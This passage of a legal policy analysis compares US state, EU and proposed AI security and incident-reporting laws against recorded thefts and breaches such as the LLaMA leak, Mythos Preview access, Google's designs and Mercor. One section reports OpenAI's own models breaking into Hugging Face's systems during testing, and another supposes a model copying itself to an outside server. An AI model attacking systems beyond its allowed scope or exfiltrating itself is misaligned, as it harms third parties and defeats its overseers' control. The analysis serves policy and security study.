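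Other EU laws require organisations to report some incidents whether or not a model is involved. Under the GDPR, an organisation must usually notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning that personal data has leaked, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk. NIS2 requires the companies it covers to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

### Copied weights and the use of a model in place

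Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model appeared online within days, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023). In their letter to Meta's chief executive, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) warned that people could use the model for spam, fraud, malware and harassment.

The largest version of LLaMA had about 65 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The European Commission's formula gives:

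6 × (6.5×10^10) × (1.4×10^12) = about 5.5×10^23 operations

This is about one-eighteenth of the EU threshold and less than 1% of the state threshold. If a developer lost the same model in the same way today, neither the state acts nor the EU Code would require it to report the loss.

The leak is still useful for testing how the laws would apply to a larger model. Suppose the example developer gave Model B's weights to 50 approved universities and one researcher posted them online. The posting would be an unauthorised transfer by an external party, because the developer authorised only the transfer to the universities. The developer might still have complied with its framework, unless it had committed in that framework to controls on what recipients could do with the weights.

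It is less certain that the weights were still "unreleased" when the researcher posted them. The senators' letter says that Meta "released" LLaMA in February 2023, when only approved researchers could obtain it. This is ordinary usage, not a legal interpretation, but it somewhat supports the narrow reading, under which Model B would have lost its protection when the company sent it to the universities.

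In the Mythos incident, the intruders used a model without copying it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access to only about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

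One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that the group guessed the model's location using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor about Anthropic's past practices. According to The Next Web, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good reason to believe its access was real. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks.

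Fortune's headline called the model "leaked", but none of these accounts reports that anyone copied its weights. The weights clause in the state acts protects only against modification and transfer, so it probably would not cover the incident. The narrow reading of "unreleased" would also have excluded Mythos once Anthropic gave it to its first customers.

The EU rules fit the incident better, assuming they applied to the preview. Article 55 protects the model itself, and the Code's security commitment expressly covers unauthorised access. The Commission could therefore ask what controls Anthropic had required of its vendor. It is less clear whether Anthropic had to report the incident. The Code's five-day rule covers a "serious" cybersecurity breach, and a company could argue that a few curious users did no serious harm. The Commission could reply that the breach was serious if people could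 find a restricted hacking tool by guessing its address, whatever they did with it.

### Stolen methods and designs

In early 2023, a hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's latest technologies from an online forum where staff discussed them. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times reported the breach more than a year later, citing two people familiar with the incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports*.

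OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* reports that the executives did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and they saw no threat to national security.

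OpenAI could make the same decision today under all four laws. The hacker took ideas from a conversation, so the weights clause would not apply. Article 55 would matter only if the stolen details had made a model or its infrastructure easier to attack. The incident would not fit the state acts' definition of a critical safety incident, and it did not involve a model in the sense the EU Code requires.

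The evidence about Ding is much stronger, because prosecutors had to prove the theft to a jury. He worked on the software behind Google's data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. The documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. While still at Google, he was setting up a company in China and telling investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology.

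In January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge overturned the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The department's announcement, which calls the case the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, is therefore out of date. The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

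The trial did not establish how much Ding's companies gained. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury Ding had never used the documents, given them to anyone or tried to sell them. In September, the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for the seriousness of what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*.

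The documents Ding copied described Google's training and serving infrastructure. Article 55 of the AI Act protects a model's physical infrastructure, but Ding only took information about the chips, servers and software and did not alter the equipment. The Commission would therefore struggle to apply Article 55 unless the designs had also revealed a weakness that someone could use to attack the data centre.

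The EU Code's definition of insider threats fits Ding well, because it includes industrial spies and disgruntled employees. But the Code's measures would have been less useful against him. Its alerts for copying to unmanaged devices cover model parameters but not chip designs, and entry logs might not have helped either. Prosecutors alleged that while Ding was in China promoting his company, he had an intern use his ID card so that he seemed to be at the office (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

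### Suppliers and stolen credentials

Developers also lose assets they have entrusted to other companies. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026, TeamPCP hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a library that programmers use to connect their software to AI services. The code collected passwords and other credentials from companies that installed it.

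Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, and published samples of what appeared to be internal messages. Mercor did not answer Fortune's questions about these claims. Reports that the hackers obtained customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects remain unconfirmed.

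Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, and two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The breach also led to a class-action lawsuit on behalf of more than 40,000 people.

The state acts do not require Mercor to protect anything because it is not a frontier developer under them. Its customers have duties, but neither the weights clause nor Article 55 clearly covers copied training data and methods. A customer's own framework might cover them. OpenAI's framework, published two months later, names training data but leaves unclear whether the promise covers data that suppliers hold.

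Laws on personal data would probably have more effect. If the example developer used a supplier like Mercor and hackers took everything the supplier had, the supplier might have to notify thousands of contractors that their personal details had leaked. No comparable rule would require it to tell the public that the hackers had also taken the example developer's private training environments.

TeamPCP reached OpenAI more directly in May. The group published 84 malicious files in 42 TanStack packages, which programmers use to build web applications, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The malware infected the computers of two OpenAI employees and took credentials from some of the company's source-code repositories.

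OpenAI said that the attackers had not compromised its user data, production systems or intellectual property (The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026)). If that is right, they entered repositories that held OpenAI's code but took only credentials. Outsiders can't easily check this. Sharma points out in *The OpenAI TanStack incident* that the statement is of limited use to companies that use OpenAI's models and need to keep evidence about incidents at their suppliers.

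None of the four laws names credentials as an asset to protect, although the security of the weights may depend on them. If a stolen credential had given access to the storage that held an unreleased model, both the weights clause and Article 55 would have been relevant. The developer would not have had to report the theft of credentials alone to a state, and probably not under the EU Code either, because no model was involved.

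### An attack by a developer's own models

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI did not lose its own weights or methods. The relevant duties were therefore those about controlling a model, including the state acts' requirement that a framework address the risks of internal use.

This is the only one of the seven incidents that clearly falls under the EU Code's reporting rules. OpenAI has signed the Code, its models carried out the attack, and the five-day rule expressly includes cyberattacks. The Code also applies throughout a model's lifecycle, so OpenAI could not avoid the rule by arguing that the models were still being tested.

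How the state acts would apply is much less certain. Nobody died, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion, so the attack could count only as deception by a model. But a model that finds a hole in its test environment has not necessarily deceived anyone. The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception, which an ordinary test of hacking skill is not. Even if the model did deceive someone and the exception did not apply, its behaviour would have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer would be the first to judge whether it did.

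### Comparing the incidents with the laws

The next table assumes that all four laws were in force at the time of each incident and that the companies had signed the EU Code. It uses LLaMA's actual size and assumes that the other models exceeded the thresholds.

| Incident | Covered by the weights clause? | Covered by Article 55? | Report to a state? | Report under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
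| LLaMA weights | No, too small | Not presumed, too small | No | No |
| OpenAI's forum | No | Only if it exposed a model | No | No |
| Google's designs | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Mercor's data | No | Doubtful | No | Probably not |
| Mythos Preview | Probably not | Yes | No | Arguable |
| OpenAI's credentials | Only if they led to weights | Only if they exposed a model | No | Probably not |
| Hugging Face | No | Doubtful | Possibly | Yes |

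The weights clause would not clearly have covered any of the seven losses. It could still be useful, because a developer that protects its weights well may also deter attackers or stop them early. But someone who wanted to prevent the losses on public record would not have started with this clause.

The state reporting rules do even less, because they depend on whether a theft leads to death or injury, and no public account links any of these incidents to either. An Attorney General who relied on mandatory reports might have learned of one of the seven incidents, and only if OpenAI had decided that its models' behaviour met the test for deception.

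### Counting the incidents by asset

| Asset | Firm evidence | Reported or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 (LLaMA) | 0 |
| Use of a model in place | 0 | 1 (Mythos Preview) |
| Algorithmic secrets and infrastructure designs | 1 (Google) | 2 (OpenAI's forum, Mercor) |
| Training data | 0 | 1 (Mercor) |
| Credentials | 1 (OpenAI) | 0 |
| Another company's systems | 1 (Hugging Face) | 0 |

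Mercor appears twice because the hackers may have taken both data and methods. The count excludes the distillation campaigns that developers disclosed in February 2026; including them would put model outputs near the top. By this count, attackers have taken methods and designs up to three times as often as weights, and there is no well-documented theft of an unreleased frontier model's weights.

One new discovery can change such a small count a great deal. Three of the seven incidents may also stem from one group's activities in the spring of 2026, because TeamPCP was behind both supply-chain attacks and the breach at Mercor reportedly helped the forum group find Mythos. If TeamPCP had chosen other targets, training data might not appear in the table.

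### Why thefts of weights may be missing

Developers may not notice that someone has copied a file, and many of the recorded intruders revealed what they had done. Lapsus$ published samples to pressure Mercor, the forum group demonstrated its access to a journalist, and whoever leaked LLaMA posted it publicly. A foreign intelligence service that stole Model B would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

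The absence of known thefts of frontier weights may prove little. If each theft has a probability *p* of becoming public, the probability that *n* independent thefts all stay secret is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if there had been five thefts, each with a 50% chance of becoming public, the probability that all five stayed secret would be about 3%. If each had only a 10% chance, it would be about 59%. Nobody knows the true value of *p*, so the absence of known thefts is reassuring only to those who already trust developers to detect and disclose them.

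Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI kept the forum intrusion private until journalists found out. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report about Mythos, after Bloomberg had seen the evidence. Laws on personal data make this bias worse. More data breaches than stolen methods may become known simply because these laws require companies to tell the people whose data they lose.

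Some claims go too far in the other direction. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online forum could reach Mythos, China had already done so, but he offered no evidence. He argued more convincingly that thousands of people at the 40 approved companies probably had access, so some unauthorised use was likely.

Thefts of methods may be even more under-recorded than thefts of weights. Copying 1.6 terabytes of weights creates network traffic that a good monitoring system might notice, but a conversation about the example developer's recipe creates none. Either kind of theft could therefore be more common, so the possibility of undetected thefts is also not a reason to worry only about weights.

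The count also gives every incident equal weight, although two infected laptops matter much less than a stolen frontier model would. Suppose, for illustration, that developers lose designs three times every four years, with $100 million of harm to the public each time, and that someone steals a dangerous model once in 20 years and causes $10 billion of harm. Stolen designs would then cause an average of $75 million of harm a year, and stolen models $500 million.

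| Kind of theft | Thefts per year | Harm per theft | Average harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | 0.75 | $100 million | $75 million |
| A dangerous model | 0.05 | $10 billion | $500 million |

The thefts of designs would be 15 times as common but do less than a sixth of the harm. These figures are invented, and different ones could reverse the result, but they show that a legislature could reasonably prioritize weights even if thieves almost never took them.

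### Attack routes and the assets at the end of them

In its 2024 study of how to secure model weights, RAND focused more on possible attack routes than on past losses. It listed 38 ways to reach a model's weights, including stolen credentials, bribed or planted employees, and attacks on suppliers. It estimated which of these would be feasible for each of five kinds of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The study is more than two years old, and RAND had no incident like the one at Hugging Face to draw on.

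RAND's list helps explain why the tally by asset is a poor forecast. Ding was an insider, TeamPCP went through software suppliers and stole credentials, and the forum group used a contractor's access. RAND considered all of these as ways to steal weights. The attackers took other things, perhaps because they wanted them or could get no further. An employee with Ding's motives and access to Model B's storage might have copied the weights in the same way.

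Newer reports suggest that the hackers who attract most attention are now criminals looking for money. Nolan reports that TeamPCP has announced plans to work with ransomware and extortion groups against the companies it has infected. In 2023, a similar campaign through the file-transfer tool MOVEit hit hundreds of organisations at once, and the extortion attempts went on for months. More AI companies may therefore discover, or admit, that they lost data in the spring of 2026.

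State-backed hackers are harder to assess. Google, which tracks hacking unusually widely, reported seeing no direct attacks by such groups on its models in 2025. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one developer's models and only the attacks Google noticed.

The attackers' routes are a better guide for the example developer than the tally. The developer cannot know whether the next thief will want Model B, the recipe or the training environments, but the thief may well get in through a contractor's account, a supplier or a piece of free software. Controls on those routes would protect all three assets.

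## Comparing wider wording that was vetoed, replaced or proposed

Legislators have considered broader wording than the weights clause. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that covered launched models, copies and some fine-tuned versions, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that covered some distilled models, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to a rewrite. Anyone drafting a security duty can still use wording from both bills, and from two later proposals in Illinois and Congress.

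### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) applied to "covered models", mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill had no revenue test, so it would have covered a company with $400 million in revenue that can leave its weights unprotected under the current state acts.

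Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to put reasonable cybersecurity protections in place for "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". The protections had to prevent unauthorised access, misuse and "unsafe post-training modifications". Like Article 55 of the AI Act, this provision imposed the duty directly, so a company could not narrow it by promising less.

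The bill counted four things as derivatives:

1. An unmodified copy of a covered model.
2. A copy that someone had modified after training, other than by fine-tuning.
3. A copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.
4. A copy that someone had combined with other software.

Backups of Model A are unmodified copies, so the bill expressly covered them. The fine-tuned version of A also qualified, because its 10^25 operations of fine-tuning cost about $22 million at the prices used earlier. A version fine-tuned with only 10^24 operations would have cost about $2.2 million, too little to qualify under the third item. Yet a thief who took it would get nearly everything in Model A. California could have argued that this version was a covered model in its own right, since its training included Model A's. The current state acts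 avoid the problem because they add the computing used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run and set no minimum cost.

SB 1047 dealt better with checkpoint D because its duty began before training, so "the covered model" had to include an unfinished model. The duty also had no exception for published weights. If an intruder replaced the official download of Model C with a dangerous version, the company would have had to show that its protections were reasonable. It would have had no such duty for copies on strangers' computers, which it did not control.

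The list of harms was much wider than the one in the weights clause. An intruder who ran Model B through a researcher's account would have had unauthorised access, even without transferring any weights. Post-training modification included removing a model's safeguards, so the duty arguably covered an intruder who switched off the classifiers around Model A.

Student model S was still outside the bill because it was too small to be a covered model and was not a copy of one. The training recipe and the private training data were also outside it, except where protecting them helped to protect a model. The bill required the operator of a very large computing cluster to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model and to be able to shut down their work, but not to secure their weights.

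### New York's bill of June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, required a large developer to write and implement a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe reasonable protections for "frontier models within the large developer's control" against unauthorised access or misuse "leading to critical harm".

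Models A and B both fit this wording. Using a model internally counted as deploying it, unless the use was for development, evaluation or legal compliance, so Model B needed a protocol even without customers. Model C is harder to place because the company controls the official copy but hardly controls a model that anyone can download.

The words "leading to critical harm" limited the duty. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through certain weapons or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The clause would probably not have covered an employee who secretly used Model B to run a profitable business.

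The bill's most unusual provision treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing used to train it cost more than $5 million. Student model S cost about $90 million, well above that threshold. The company could still have disputed whether S met two other parts of the definition. The smaller model had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, and the distillation had to use supervised learning, which would exclude a student trained only by reinforcement learning on its teacher's grades.

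This rule would have affected ordinary products. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* notes that developers often use distillation to make cheaper versions of their flagship models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini. The bill as introduced in the New York State Assembly went further. It set no minimum cost for distilled models, so a distilled model that cost a few thousand dollars to train could have counted as a frontier model.

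The bill was less clear about the fine-tuned version of Model A. A frontier model had to cost more than $100 million, counting only the computing in its "final training run". If the final run was the fine-tuning, the cost was $22 million and the version did not qualify. The New York bill therefore covered S more clearly than the fine-tuned version of Model A, while SB 1047 did the reverse.

It also gave little protection to checkpoint D, which had not passed 10^26 operations. A new company that had never deployed a model could have finished training one before it needed a protocol.

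### Reporting a theft before anyone is hurt

New York's first bill required developers to report "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights". The bill listed unauthorised use of a frontier model separately. An incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but it didn't have to injure anyone. SB 1047 had a similar list and condition, and both bills set a 72-hour deadline for reporting.

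Suppose again that a thief copies Model B on 1 March and the company finds out on 10 March. Under either bill, the company would have had to report the theft by 13 March if it met the condition on risk. The company could have argued that the theft did not meet that condition because the thief's plans were unknown. That argument would be weak for a model that could help someone build a weapon, and stronger for one with no special dangers.

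The same wording would have changed the results for some of the recorded incidents. Members of an online forum used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation, and Anthropic had restricted that model because of its hacking ability, so there would have been a good case for reporting the incident. The attack on Hugging Face would probably also have qualified, because New York's list included a model acting on its own and not at a user's request. The thefts of Google's designs and Mercor's data would still have gone unreported, since neither involved a model's weights or its use.

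### What the governors objected to

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to choosing which models to regulate by size and cost. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to basic uses of large models while ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

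Newsom's veto message did not mention derivatives or the cybersecurity duty, so it is poor evidence that California rejected either. If anything, its point about small models supports covering student model S. Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and has no rule for distilled models.

Hochul's objection had more to do with the bill's wording. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, in which she wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She described the agreed changes as clarifications, including frameworks with standardised criteria. The quoted passage does not single out the security clause, distilled models or the incident definition.

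New York's final wording seems to reflect an effort to match California more than any judgment about which assets matter. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that Hochul's proposed rewrite used SB 53's test of $500 million in annual revenue. The legislature's bill had covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Berman and Oberfield attribute the softer text partly to lobbying by technology companies. The legislature dropped the distilled models and the wider incident definition when it adopted the replacement in March 2026.

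### Illinois's SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) is a separate bill from SB 315, which became the Illinois act. It calls for a summary of a developer's "cybersecurity practices relating to frontier models" and includes the weights clause in almost the same words as the state acts.

The added phrase does not include the word "unreleased" or a list of harms. It would cover Model A after launch, the official copy of Model C, and an intruder who ran Model B in place. It might even cover the training recipe, since the recipe relates to frontier models in the ordinary sense, although a company could argue that practices for protecting research are a different subject.

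The bill would also treat a model as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $100 million, even if it used fewer than 10^26 operations. Checkpoint D, which cost about $160 million, would qualify, but student model S, at $90 million, would not. The scope of the clause would vary with chip rental prices. If chips cost $2.50 an hour instead of $2, S would cost about $112 million and would also qualify.

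SB 3444 would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it published a protocol and a transparency report. The bill would not impose a free-standing duty, so a company that ignored the security clause would lose only this protection. The protection also depends on whether the developer followed its protocol "prior to the release of the frontier model". Read literally, this would let the example developer relax its controls on Model A the day after launch and keep the protection. The summary of its practices need only be "high-level", so the broad phrase might produce very little detail.

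### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act) is a U.S. House bill whose text is dated 22 July 2026. It would require large developers to have a framework covering "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

The bill's wording differs from the weights clause in two ways, and both would help. It uses "nonpublic" instead of "unreleased", which would settle the dispute over Model A, because that model's weights have never been public. It also omits "by internal or external parties", so a model that copied itself to an outside server would have made an unauthorised transfer, whether or not a model counts as a party.

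Its rule on incidents is simpler than New York's first version. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, within 72 hours, even without an injury or evidence of increased risk. The company would have to report the theft of Model B by 13 March in every case. The rule fits the Mythos incident less well, because the intruders used the model but may never have had access to its weights.

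The bill leaves several gaps. Running a model in place is neither modification nor transfer. Checkpoint D has the same problem as under the state acts, because the bill defines a frontier model the same way. Distilled models, methods and training data are not on the framework's list. Frameworks must address the matters on that list "at a minimum", and a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for them, so the official could perhaps add infrastructure or data by regulation.

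For the example developer, this wording might replace the state clauses instead of adding to them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reports that the bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. It also reports that the sponsor's summary names the California, New York and Illinois acts. Roll Call describes another federal proposal whose frameworks would cover "nonpublic model weights", for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

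### The example developer's assets under each text

The table assumes that each text is in force and that the company is large enough for it to apply.

| Asset or harm | SB 1047 | New York, June 2025 | SB 3444 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Model B | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Model C, official copy | Covered | Unclear | Covered | Not covered |
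| Checkpoint D | Probably covered | Not yet | Covered, by cost | Not yet |
| Fine-tuned version of A | Covered | Unclear | Probably covered | Covered |
| Student model S | Not covered | Probably covered | Just below the cost test | Not covered |
| Use of a model in place | Covered | Covered if it could cause critical harm | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Data centre and chips | Only to protect a model | Only to protect a model | Possibly | Only to protect weights |
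| Training recipe and private data | Not covered | Not covered | Doubtful | Not covered |

None of these texts covers every asset, and none expressly names methods or training data. To protect them, a legislature would need to write a new clause and settle the dispute over whether a safety duty should extend to secrets.

### Broad and narrow wording

Broad terms leave fewer gaps, which matters because a drafter cannot predict what an attacker will want. A duty to protect "the model" could plausibly cover the optimiser states saved with checkpoint D, which the weights clause leaves out. Broad terms also give a company less reason to argue after a theft about whether the law covered the stolen asset, when it should be explaining its precautions.

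A duty is easier to check when the law names a specific asset. If the law protects nonpublic weights, an auditor can ask the example developer for a list of every place where it stores them, choose ten, and compare their access logs with the framework. Nobody could list all the "practices relating to frontier models", so the auditor would struggle to say whether an omission was a breach.

Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticised New York's first bill for letting the attorney general determine what counted as an "unreasonable risk". That criticism was about the bill's general risk standard, but requiring "reasonable" protections for a loosely defined asset would raise the same problem.

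Broad wording can still be specific. SB 1047 listed the derivatives it covered, and it required a company's protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. New York's bill had a similar requirement when introduced, but the version that passed did not. Keeping the requirement would have made companies' protocols more specific, though it might not have satisfied Hochul, who wanted more specific obligations in the law itself.

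Much of the extra coverage in these texts comes from the harms they list, not the assets they name. Adding "derivatives" to the current state acts would achieve little, because those acts already include fine-tuned versions. Adding unauthorised access and use to the listed harms would cover the intruder in the researcher's account and probably the Mythos incident, and the protected asset would still be a set of files that an auditor can find. "Nonpublic" is easier to check than "unreleased", since anyone can see whether weights are available for download. To cover checkpoint D, the law would need a further phrase that includes models a company intends to train past the threshold. An auditor could check that intention against the training plan.

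The choice of harms also affects how easily an auditor can check whether a developer has met the duty. An auditor can tell from a log that someone copied Model B without approval, but it is much harder to tell whether an employee with permission to use Model B was misusing it. "Unauthorised use" would therefore be a safer choice for a drafter than "misuse".
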